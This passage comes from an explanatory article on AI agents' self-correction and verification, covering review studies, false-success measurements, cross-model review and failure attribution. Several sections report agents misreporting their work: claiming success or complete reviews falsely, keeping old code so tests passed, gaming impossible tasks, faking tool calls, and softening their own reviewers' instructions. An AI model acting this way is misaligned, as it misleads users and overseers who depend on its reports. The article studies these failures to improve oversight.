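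High entropy suggests that the model may be making something up, but it can also mean that the question has several good answers. Low entropy shows only that the model is consistent, although *HalluScan* treats it as a sign of factual grounding. For example, if an agent's context includes the line "Backup complete", ten answers from the agent will probably all say that the backup finished, even if it didn't, and the entropy will be zero.

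Generating repeated answers also makes the method computationally intensive. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with a statistical method that needs 41% fewer answers, on average, for the same performance. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated answers by training a simple classifier to predict the entropy from the model's internal activity. On Llama-2-7B, the classifier was less accurate than methods that used ten times as much computation.

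### Stated confidence

A model can also state how likely its answer is to be right. These numbers are useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are right. A developer can only check calibration by comparing the ratings with known results. The tests of AMV-Guard showed that raw confidence scores can fail badly. A model can also be confident in a false answer, just as its samples can agree on one.

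Even an accurate confidence score wouldn't show whether a review will help. Zhang points out that a review may leave a doubtful answer wrong, or may replace a confident right answer with a wrong one. Zhang therefore trained small classifiers to decide, from the first answer alone, whether the model should review it. The classifiers used measures of the model's confidence and other signs, such as bad formatting.

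On the yes-or-no reading questions, reviewing every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but reviewing only the answers the classifier chose raised it to 86.0%. On a test of causal reasoning, reviewing every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the classifier to choose which answers to review left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that every classifier was tested on fresh questions.

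*Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applies a similar idea to single steps of reasoning. If the best candidate for the next step has a confidence below 0.5, the model reconsiders it under a prompt that doesn't assume a mistake. Results varied between tests but improved overall.

### The early negative results

Several papers in 2023 reported that models did better after reviewing their own answers. Huang and colleagues found that some of these experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so review could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Under this rule, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on school mathematics. When the models had to decide for themselves whether to keep an answer, two rounds of review lowered GPT-3.5 from 75.9% to 74.7%, GPT-4 from 95.5% to 89.0% and Llama-2 from 62.0% to 36.5%.

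Other gains from review came from a poor first prompt. Self-Refine reported that review raised a model's score on one writing task from 44% to 67%, but the review prompt explained the requirements more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and review lowered the score to 75.1%.

Tyen and colleagues studied finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to simple tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, and asked models to name the first wrong step. In one solution, the model left out one of the four words it was sorting. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were, but GPT-4, the best model tested, was right only 52.9% of the time.

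Tyen and colleagues then told PaLM 2, which had written the solutions, where each mistake was, and it redid the work from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when it restarted from a random step. They concluded that finding mistakes was the main obstacle. In simulations, redoing the work fixed more answers than it broke on most tasks once the mistake-finder was about 60% to 70% accurate.

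Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enabled models to correct themselves on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as lists whose items the model can check one at a time. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback or large-scale training.

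### Finding errors with longer reasoning

Tyen and colleagues' result doesn't hold for newer models that reason at length before answering. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) repeated the test with such models. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model correctly named the first wrong step. The two Qwen3 models are the same size, but only the "Thinking" version reasons at length.

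| Model | Matching brackets | Logical deduction | Arithmetic | Tracking objects | Sorting words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 15.2 | 57.2 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 38.1 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 50.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.5 | 78.3 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 50.7 |
| o3 | 88.7 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 64.3 |

All of these mistakes were in another model's work. Von Recum and colleagues tested whether models recover when their own reasoning is disturbed. They took problems that nine open models had all solved, cut each model's reasoning at one of five points and inserted a disturbance, such as a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. The models usually still reached the right answer, though less often when the disturbance came early. Recovery often began with a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check". Paraphrasing the reasoning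 kept its content but removed many of these phrases, and accuracy fell. Some disturbances also more than tripled the length of the reasoning.

Reasoning models rarely change an answer once they have reached it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models. The models often kept reasoning after reaching an answer and then gave an answer again. Over 90% of these further passages left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The extra reasoning made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also did more of it on easy problems than on hard ones.

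*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), a smaller study, found even less benefit. When DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after answering, it corrected five of its failures, all of them formatting errors. QwQ, another reasoning model, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

The two sets of results are compatible because they cover different stages of answering. Kang and colleagues count only what happens after the first complete answer, when the model may already have corrected the mistakes it can recognise. The recovery test also inserted an error into sound reasoning, which should be easier to notice than a mistake that follows from the model's own misunderstanding.

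### The same mistake in one's own text

A model may fail to correct itself because it doesn't know the right answer, or because it doesn't use what it knows. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer. In the other, the wrong answer is the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. A model that corrects the error only when it is in the user's message has the knowledge but doesn't use it when the error is in its own reply.

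The test has three sets of errors: wrong answers to trivial questions such as 1 + 1, mistakes inserted into solutions to school mathematics problems, and real mistakes by models. Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text).

For example, if a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time after a user's error and 21% after its own, the blind spot is 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without long reasoning, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

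When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 12% of cases without reasoning, 87% with "Wait" added, and 84% in its reasoning mode. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

Tsui attributes the problem to training data. In the ordinary training sets examined, at least half of the examples contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two sets written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections, its blind spot fell by 76%. The model also improved on mathematics, although most of the examples were not about mathematics, so it seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself.

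Tsui also compared the internal activity of two small models when the error was the user's and when it was in the model's own text, and found a consistent difference. Shifting the activity towards the "user's error" pattern made the models correct more of the errors in their own text. Adding "Wait" barely changed this pattern, so it must work in another way.

It isn't clear that authorship causes the blind spot. After the user's error, the model starts a new reply, which is a natural moment to object, whereas after its own error the answer looks finished and the most likely next step is to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of authorship. A request for a review also starts a new reply, so it may remove part of the problem.

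Tests with inserted errors may also overstate how much the blind spot matters in practice. When Tsui took errors that models had actually made and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. These are the errors they could have caught in their own output but didn't. The rest may have been beyond their knowledge, in which case presenting them as a user's would not help.

*RiddleBench* (2025) found a similar gap in a reasoning model. QwQ-32B correctly judged another model's faulty reasoning in 44.1% of cases and its own in 17.3%. However, the two sets of reasoning were different, and a model's own mistakes are presumably the hardest for it to detect.

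Tsui suggests passing one agent's output to another so that the second agent sees the errors as someone else's. A handoff note already does this when the program labels it as another agent's work. That may help with obvious mistakes, but Gong and colleagues found that changing the label on a faulty draft made no detectable difference to how often the next model followed the draft.

### Training a model to correct itself

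Developers can also train models to review their work. SCoRe (2024) has the model answer twice and uses reinforcement learning to improve the second attempt. S²R (2025) trains the model to verify and correct its answers. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) concludes from this work that reinforcement learning makes self-correction usable and that imitating worked examples does not. Tsui's result with 5,306 examples suggests that imitation can help, at least for inserted errors.

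Useful corrections are rare in ordinary training runs, so *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) builds examples of them from attempts the model has already made. During reinforcement learning, a model usually tries each question several times, and some attempts succeed while others fail. The method puts a wrong attempt before a right one to show a successful correction. It also includes examples in which a right answer stays right, and treats any pair that ends in a wrong answer as something to avoid. The model therefore learns when to change an answer and when to keep it.

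A model that corrects itself more often isn't necessarily more accurate. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) compared several training methods on mathematics problems. Models trained with some of the methods made many corrections but had low final accuracy, while those trained with the paper's own method made fewer corrections and were more accurate.

Training on corrections can also raise a model's final accuracy without teaching it to correct itself, so final accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model repairs its mistakes or makes fewer. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions that stopped at the first answer or continued through up to six answers. All the solutions were right, and each training set had the same total length. The models trained on the longest solutions scored about 4 points higher, but 3.75 points came from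 better first answers and only 0.3 from later changes.

### How far the early results still hold

Asking a model to review its answers no longer generally lowers accuracy, but it still often does. Zhang tested 29 open models on three sets of questions. Reviewing every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found that review improved the combined results of five models on every task, though they had chosen tasks where it seemed likely to help.

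The table applies the formula to examples from both studies. All figures are percentages except those in the last column. The first four rows come from Zhang and the rest from Stav and colleagues.

| Model and task | Right at first (a) | Wrong answers repaired (r) | Right answers damaged (b) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 17.4 | 35.0 | 19.1 | +25.5 |
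| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 89.3 | 35.0 | 5.4 | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, reading | 85.8 | 20.7 | 1.4 | +1.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, school mathematics | 92.5 | 27.3 | 2.5 | −0.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic formulas | 75.6 | 73.7 | 0 | +17.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice puzzles | 35.0 | 19.6 | 37.9 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, expert multiple choice | 16.5 | 18.6 | 51.5 | +7.0 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller model's score rose by 25.5 points and the larger model's fell by 1.1, even though the larger model changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. The smaller model's first score was very low for school mathematics, so its gain may partly reflect a poor first attempt, as in the experiments that Huang and colleagues criticised.

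Review worked best on the logic formulas, where the model must choose true or false for each variable so that the formula is true. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula. On these problems, review removed about two thirds of the errors on average and almost never made a correct answer wrong. In a set of varied puzzles, the gains were also larger for the kinds that two other models had rated as easier to verify.

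The gain on the expert questions is less convincing. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed more than half of its right answers, so it probably couldn't distinguish them from wrong ones and may have just guessed again. When five out of six answers are wrong, guessing again loses few right ones. In a word game where a player gives clues to a partner, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

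Stronger models gained less from review. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score on the varied puzzles rose by about one point, possibly because it had already corrected itself while reasoning. Neither study compares review with a vote over several answers using the same amount of compute, so voting might achieve even the larger gains with less compute.

It makes most sense for an agent to review its own work when an answer is hard to find but easy to check against text already in its context. An agent that has planned a trip, for example, can add up the prices and compare the total and the dates with the user's limits. Asking the agent whether it is sure gives it nothing definite to check and may lead it to abandon a good plan.

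## Checking work against tools, tests and other models

An agent can get new evidence by checking sources, running tests or querying a database, but it still interprets that evidence itself. A fresh copy of the model, a different model or a person may interpret the work differently, though they may have only the same misleading text to work from.

### Rereading the source

An agent can check a claim by rereading the file, web page or tool output it came from, which uses a tool call and the tokens needed to read the source. This catches miscopied figures, lost qualifications and guesses that were later restated as facts. It can't catch a mistake in the source itself, and an old log won't show what has happened since.

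The agent also has to read the relevant text. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review folders of files, such as a software repository or a collection of mathematical proofs, that contained planted defects. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read every line needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. In 17.8% of the runs in which agents opened every file, they read less than half of the text.

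### Running code and tests

A test shows what a program does with a given input. Someone has to write the tests, and each can take seconds or hours to run. A pass covers only the cases tested, and an agent that misunderstands the task may repeat the misunderstanding in both the program and its tests.

A test can also pass because it never runs the new code. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), which draws mostly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for a result. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program calling the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. When he asked whether it had actually converted the program, it said no. He also found that the models tended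 to use narrow tests they could expect to pass rather than tests of the whole program, even when he asked for the latter.

Some fields have much stronger checks than others. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from its rules, although the agent may still have proved the wrong statement. In chemistry, the developers of the ChemCrow agent reported that GPT-4 could not reliably separate correct results from flawed ones. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) takes both examples as evidence that a result is trustworthy when its acceptance depends on something other than the model's own judgment.

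Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems that carry out research. Code was released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run were released for only 38%. Also, 38% described a way of checking that their findings were new. Nine systems fed their results back into further experiments without human involvement. Only one of those nine had its results externally validated as it ran, and that system predates language-model agents. The percentages are approximate because the people coding the papers agreed less about novelty checks than about released files.

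### Querying the state of the environment

Many tasks end with a change outside the conversation, such as a refund or a cancelled booking. The agent can check that the change was made by reading the record back, usually with a single query. This catches actions that failed silently, but it doesn't show whether the saved value is the one the user wanted. A query made too early can also miss a change still in progress.

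Agents often announce success when a check of the environment would show that they failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured this "false success" in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, using models from eight families. A program compared the final state of the environment with the state the task required. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. Most conversations succeeded, so false successes made up only about a tenth of the total. If every agent that succeeded also said so, 11% to 12% of the announcements of success were false.

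The share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasoned at length, but it used the reasoning to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could inspect the state independently, false claims followed only 3% of failures. This suggests that independent checking may reduce false claims, but Advani had only one such domain and can't rule out other differences between domains.

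Asking another model to read the conversation is a poor substitute for running the query. Advani tested five judges, sometimes giving them the full task specification, and measured how often a judge rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best judge scored 0.64. Confident wording made the judges more likely to conclude that the agent had finished, whether or not it had. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on held-out tasks.

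Advani also reports that when each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge, because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could have caught only 22% of them by flagging 10% of conversations. The scores of 0.83 and 0.64 are a better comparison because they don't depend on how common false successes are. The classifier needs training examples from the domain where it will be used. When it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.7.

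### Reports of work that nobody did

A file review may leave the environment unchanged, so there is no final state to inspect, but the log of tool calls still shows which files the agent opened. Smyth and colleagues compared this log with the final report in 1,140 runs of twelve models. The files fit in every model's context window, and the agent was instructed to explain the scope of its review.

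Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, even though a single line from a file was enough to count as opening it. The table shows, in percentages, what agents reported in those runs.

| Model | Runs with an unopened file | Claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59.0 | 0 | 41.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 73.6 | 1.9 | 24.5 |
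| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 57.6 | 37.3 | 5.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 9.8 | 65.9 | 24.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 51.7 | 13.3 | 35.0 |
| All twelve models | 67.9 | 52.8 | 27.5 | 19.6 |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Requiring agents to divide the work among subagents increased the number of complete reviews, but agents didn't disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues designed the five review tasks to be demanding, partly by trying them on Claude Opus, so these rates may be lower in ordinary work.

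Developers also report this problem in their system cards, the documents that describe the tests of a new model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic now scores "false completion claims" in its cards. In the card for Opus 5, it acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work. Greenblatt cites a related finding from the card for Claude Mythos Preview, that the model gamed the scoring of about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to.

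In everyday use, Greenblatt saw much more overstatement than the system cards had led him to expect, although he gives models unusually hard tasks. One agent ran a script to set up new computers, saw errors showing that the script had failed, and told him the job was done. In April 2026 he estimated about a 70% chance that such behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year. Smyth and colleagues still found the problem in newer models than the ones he used.

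Comparing an agent's report with the tool log takes little effort, but the agent must not be able to alter the log. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

### A fresh instance of the same model

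A new session removes the conversation that led the agent to its answer. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, describes a simple procedure:

1. Save the finished code or document and discard the conversation that produced it.
2. Open a new session and give the model only the finished work.
3. Ask it to check facts, internal consistency, fit with the intended use, possible misreadings and omissions.
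4. Use its findings to revise the work.

Reviewing work in a fresh session typically takes 5,000 tokens of input or less, whereas the original conversation may exceed 50,000. Song tested this method on 30 samples of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Fresh sessions scored 28.6% on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%.

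Song first claimed that review in a fresh session was better than a single self-review, but withdrew the claim because the advantage did not hold across runs once a run with unreliable records was excluded. Song still found that review in a fresh session was better than a second review in the original session. Even in fresh sessions, the model found only 27% of the planted errors.

A model can repeat its mistake even when it can't see its earlier reasoning. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged answers in a fresh session. The judges accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers on average. They didn't know which model had written an answer, yet all six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after adjusting for how lenient each judge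 was and how convincing each model's errors were. Even when the models worked through the question again without seeing the wrong answer, they gave the same answer or one compatible with it 79.0% of the time.

Narrower questions helped somewhat. Suppose one answer places a shadow in the left lung and another places it in the right. A fresh instance that sees neither answer can report which side the shadow is on, and a fixed rule then determines which answer the report supports. When Jin and colleagues tested this method, it caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones.

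A fresh instance can also inherit the old misunderstanding through a write-up. Redwood Research's Greenblatt found that reviewers often believed a worker's exaggerated account. Telling them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved generally improved the reviews, but occasionally they still believed the account. Workers that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the reviews less critical. It therefore seems safer for a person or a fixed program to write the review request and to give the reviewer the files and logs as well as the worker's account.

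### How shared blind spots weaken a second opinion

The value of a reviewer depends on which errors it catches. Suppose an agent and a reviewer each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent,

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

of errors get past both. If the reviewer instead misses 70% of the errors that the agent missed, the share is

0.2 × 0.7 = 14%.

The review then removes less than a third of the errors that the agent left, instead of four fifths.

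Adding more reviewers with the same blind spots hardly helps. The 14% could arise, for example, if no model of this kind could detect 13.5% of the errors and each model independently missed 7.5% of the rest. A third reviewer would then lower the share of errors that every reviewer misses from 14% to about 13.5%, and further reviewers could barely lower it more. If the reviewers' misses were independent, a third reviewer would lower that share from 4% to 0.8%. When reviewers share blind spots, a test that misses errors for different reasons would be more useful than another reviewer, because catching 90% of the remaining errors would reduce the 14% to 1.4%.

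Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, provides the data to measure this overlap for two real reviewers. Opus 4.6 in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 planted errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64 with the same instructions. Of the 94 errors Opus missed, GPT-5.4 also missed 65, or 69%. However, GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors, so most of the 69% reflects its high overall miss rate rather than a weakness the two models share. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed about 54 of the same errors instead of 65.

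Together, the two models found 85 errors, while two fresh sessions with Opus found 64. A mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The 85 also came from one of the better pairings. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and pairs of Opus reviews found 30% to 43%. A program matched findings to planted errors partly by line number, so it could credit a finding that pointed to the right line for the wrong reason.

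A different model also makes mistakes as a reviewer. When false alarms seemed to come from gaps in a reviewer's knowledge, the reviewer most often claimed that a feature or tool in the work didn't exist. A weaker reviewer may not be worth using, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no better than Opus reviewing its own work.

Catching more errors doesn't always lead to better results. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), self-review flagged the largest share of errors, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers and brought no significant gain in accuracy. A reviewer from another model family flagged fewer errors and brought the only significant gain. Its rejections led to a repair 43% of the time, compared with 15% for self-review. Self-review did little damage mainly because the model doing the task ignored 15 of the 18 false rejections. It changed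 a right answer to a wrong one in the other three cases.

### How often models make the same mistake

If two models would give different wrong answers, comparing them at least reveals a disagreement. If they would give the same wrong answer, the second model confirms the mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures this by having two models answer a question several times and pairing every answer from one with every answer from the other:

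correlated wrong-answer agreement = (pairs with the same wrong answer) / (pairs with at least one wrong answer).

Suppose two models each answer a question five times, and each gives the right answer twice and the same wrong answer three times. Of the 25 possible pairs of answers, nine match on the wrong answer and four are both right. Agreement is measured over the 21 pairs with at least one wrong answer, so it is 9/21, or 43%. Unrelated models can also choose the same plausible wrong option, so high agreement doesn't prove that two models learned the same false belief.

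Other measurements use simpler definitions, but they all show substantial overlap in errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to Song, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. More accurate models did this more often, as did models from the same developer, so two leading models may share more errors than two less accurate ones.

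In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote didn't show which one.

The pattern also appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical of human forecasters. These figures can't be used directly in the calculation for an agent and its reviewer, because finding a mistake in finished work is a different task from answering a question. But they do suggest that the 4% figure, which assumes independent misses, is too optimistic.

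### A person as the last check

A person may know things that aren't in the agent's files, such as what the user meant or which system must not go offline. But people's time is scarce, and a person who reads only the agent's report can't see which files the agent didn't open. Greenblatt once spent time having a model combine several solutions to a problem, and the model's summary didn't make clear that one of them worked by cheating. The model confirmed the cheating as soon as he asked.

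People can save time by checking only the most suspicious cases. Among 1,000 conversations that appear to have succeeded, about 70 would be false successes. A person who used Advani's classifier to pick the 100 most suspicious conversations, then checked those against the database, would find about 50 of the false successes and miss the other 20.

An agent can also ask a person for specific decisions. *HERA* (2026) describes an agent for measuring quantum devices. After each session, a review agent searches the notes and transcript for problems, such as a rule that the agent misread, and drafts changes to the agent's written instructions. The human operator decides on each change separately. The review agent also records what a later session should show if an accepted change worked, and checks for it next time. The operator's decision therefore doesn't have to be right the first time, as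 long as someone looks at the later evidence.

### Four verdicts on a claim

A check also needs a rule about what happens next. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GAMMA*, built such a rule into a system for simulated robots. The robots' tasks depend on earlier events, such as which container hides a cube after several containers have changed places. One model watches the camera images and writes short notes, and another reads only the notes and chooses the next step. Before a claim by either model takes effect, a program compares it with visual evidence, such as the positions of objects in recent frames, and gives one of four verdicts:

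- **Admit.** The evidence supports the claim, so it takes effect. If a note says that the robot has pressed a button, the program looks for the button to disappear under the gripper.
- **Defer.** The evidence hasn't appeared yet. If the button is still visible in every frame, the claim waits, the robot keeps trying to press it, and the program checks again at each step.
- **Correct.** The claim is right except for a detail that the evidence can supply. If a note gives the wrong position for a cube, the program substitutes the position of the nearest matching object.
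- **Reject.** The program discards duplicates and claims that the model isn't competent to make. The models could do no better than guess whether a curved movement was clockwise, so a program calculates the direction and discards the model's version.

The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded when Liu and colleagues removed one verdict at a time.

| Checks in use | All 16 tasks | A button-pressing task | A route-tracing task |
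|---|---|---|---|
| All four verdicts | 66.0 | 84.4 | 98.9 |
| No "correct" | 65.0 | 86.2 | 97.5 |
| No "defer" | 62.7 | 56.7 | 97.8 |
| No "reject" | 55.1 | 83.2 | 3.3 |
| No checks | 51.2 | 58.2 | 2.1 |

Removing "defer" did the most harm in tasks where the robot had to press buttons, because the model tended to report a press when one usually happens, whether or not it had seen one. Almost all the harm from removing "reject" came from three of the 16 tasks, including two where a program replaced the model's judgment about direction. The overall average therefore reflects the choice of tasks as much as the effect of the verdict. When a much smaller model wrote and read the notes, the checks raised the success rate from 32.3% to 57.4%. This gain was larger than the bigger model's, presumably because the smaller model made more false claims.

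These results come only from simulation. Someone also had to decide in advance what evidence each kind of claim requires, which is easier for "the robot pressed the button" than for "the report covers the main objections". If the evidence never appears, the robot waits until it runs out of time and fails the task, though it doesn't go on as if the step had succeeded.

### Checking the backup

In the database migration, the agent has inherited the line "Backup complete" and is about to delete the old database. It would learn something different from each check.

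| Check | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the tool's original reply | The tool reported only that the backup had started | Whether the backup finished afterwards |
| Restore the backup on a spare server | The file opens and the company's software can use it | Customers who signed up after the backup began |
| Compare row counts and latest entries in the old database and the copy | Missing or recent records | Damaged contents in rows that exist |
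| Ask a fresh instance that sees only the note | The note gives no evidence that the backup finished | The actual state of the backup |
| Ask a different model that can read the log | A log entry that the agent misread | An error that the log doesn't record |
| Ask the database administrator | Another team still uses the old database | A crash that the agent's report doesn't mention |

If the fresh instance and the different model both receive only the handoff note, their agreement is almost no evidence about the backup. One successful restore is better evidence than any number of these opinions. A restore takes longer than reading the log, but the earlier calculation easily justifies ten minutes of testing before an irreversible deletion. The test still can't replace the administrator's approval, because even a perfect backup doesn't show that the company is ready to lose the original.

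The program that runs the agent could apply Liu and colleagues' four verdicts before allowing the deletion. It would admit "Backup complete" if the log showed that the backup had finished and the restored copy matched the original. If the backup was still running, it would defer the claim, block the deletion and check again later, while the agent worked on other parts of the migration. If the backup had finished but the note gave the wrong file name, the program would correct the name. The company could also decide that only the backup tool may report a backup's status. The program would then reject the agent's line, however plausible, and read the status from the tool.

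## Tracing and repairing an error once it is found

A failed check shows that something is wrong, but not where the mistake began or what else depends on it. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the median distance from the start of the error to the visible failure was about two thirds of the run, and any step in between could have built on the error. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites a measure of the damage such errors cause. It comes from ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix several bugs in the same code. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the code was reset to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from the code their earlier repairs had left.

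### The decisive error

Researchers call the search for the source of a failure "failure attribution". Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define its target. Take a failed run τ, replace the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone, and let everything after step t go correctly. Call the result τ⁽ᵗ⁾, and let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. The error at step t is decisive if

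Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0.

The decisive error, or source, is the earliest step whose correction would change the outcome.

Read literally, this definition is too broad. A run usually succeeds if every step after t is correct, so a trivial slip that the agent fixed one step later can meet the definition. Later methods therefore add conditions. For example, *CoLFA* (2026) has a model distinguish the step that introduced an error from steps that passed it on, and from errors that the agent later corrected.

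*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) uses a test that can also be applied by hand. If a step had valid inputs but produced a wrong output, the error began there. If one of its inputs was already wrong, the search moves back to the step that supplied it. In the database migration, an agent schedules the deletion of the old database because of an incorrect note that reads "Backup complete", so the search moves back to the step that produced the note. That step was based on an accurate tool reply, so the error began there.

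### Naming the agent and naming the step

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed attempts at questions that mostly require web research. In 126 of these attempts, an algorithm assembled the team of agents, and the runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from one hand-built team and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, and were at first unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

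Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it identified a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake.

Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac (2025), in *Where Did It All Go Wrong?*, proposed a more elaborate method called ECHO. For each step, it supplies the full text of the neighbouring steps and progressively shorter extracts of more distant ones. Three copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet then analyse the run under different instructions, such as demanding clear proof or questioning the obvious explanation. They vote, with each vote weighted by confidence.

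The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model did not know the right answer to the original question.

| Method | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Halving the log | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |
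| ECHO | 67.2 | 27.2 | 67.9 | 26.8 |

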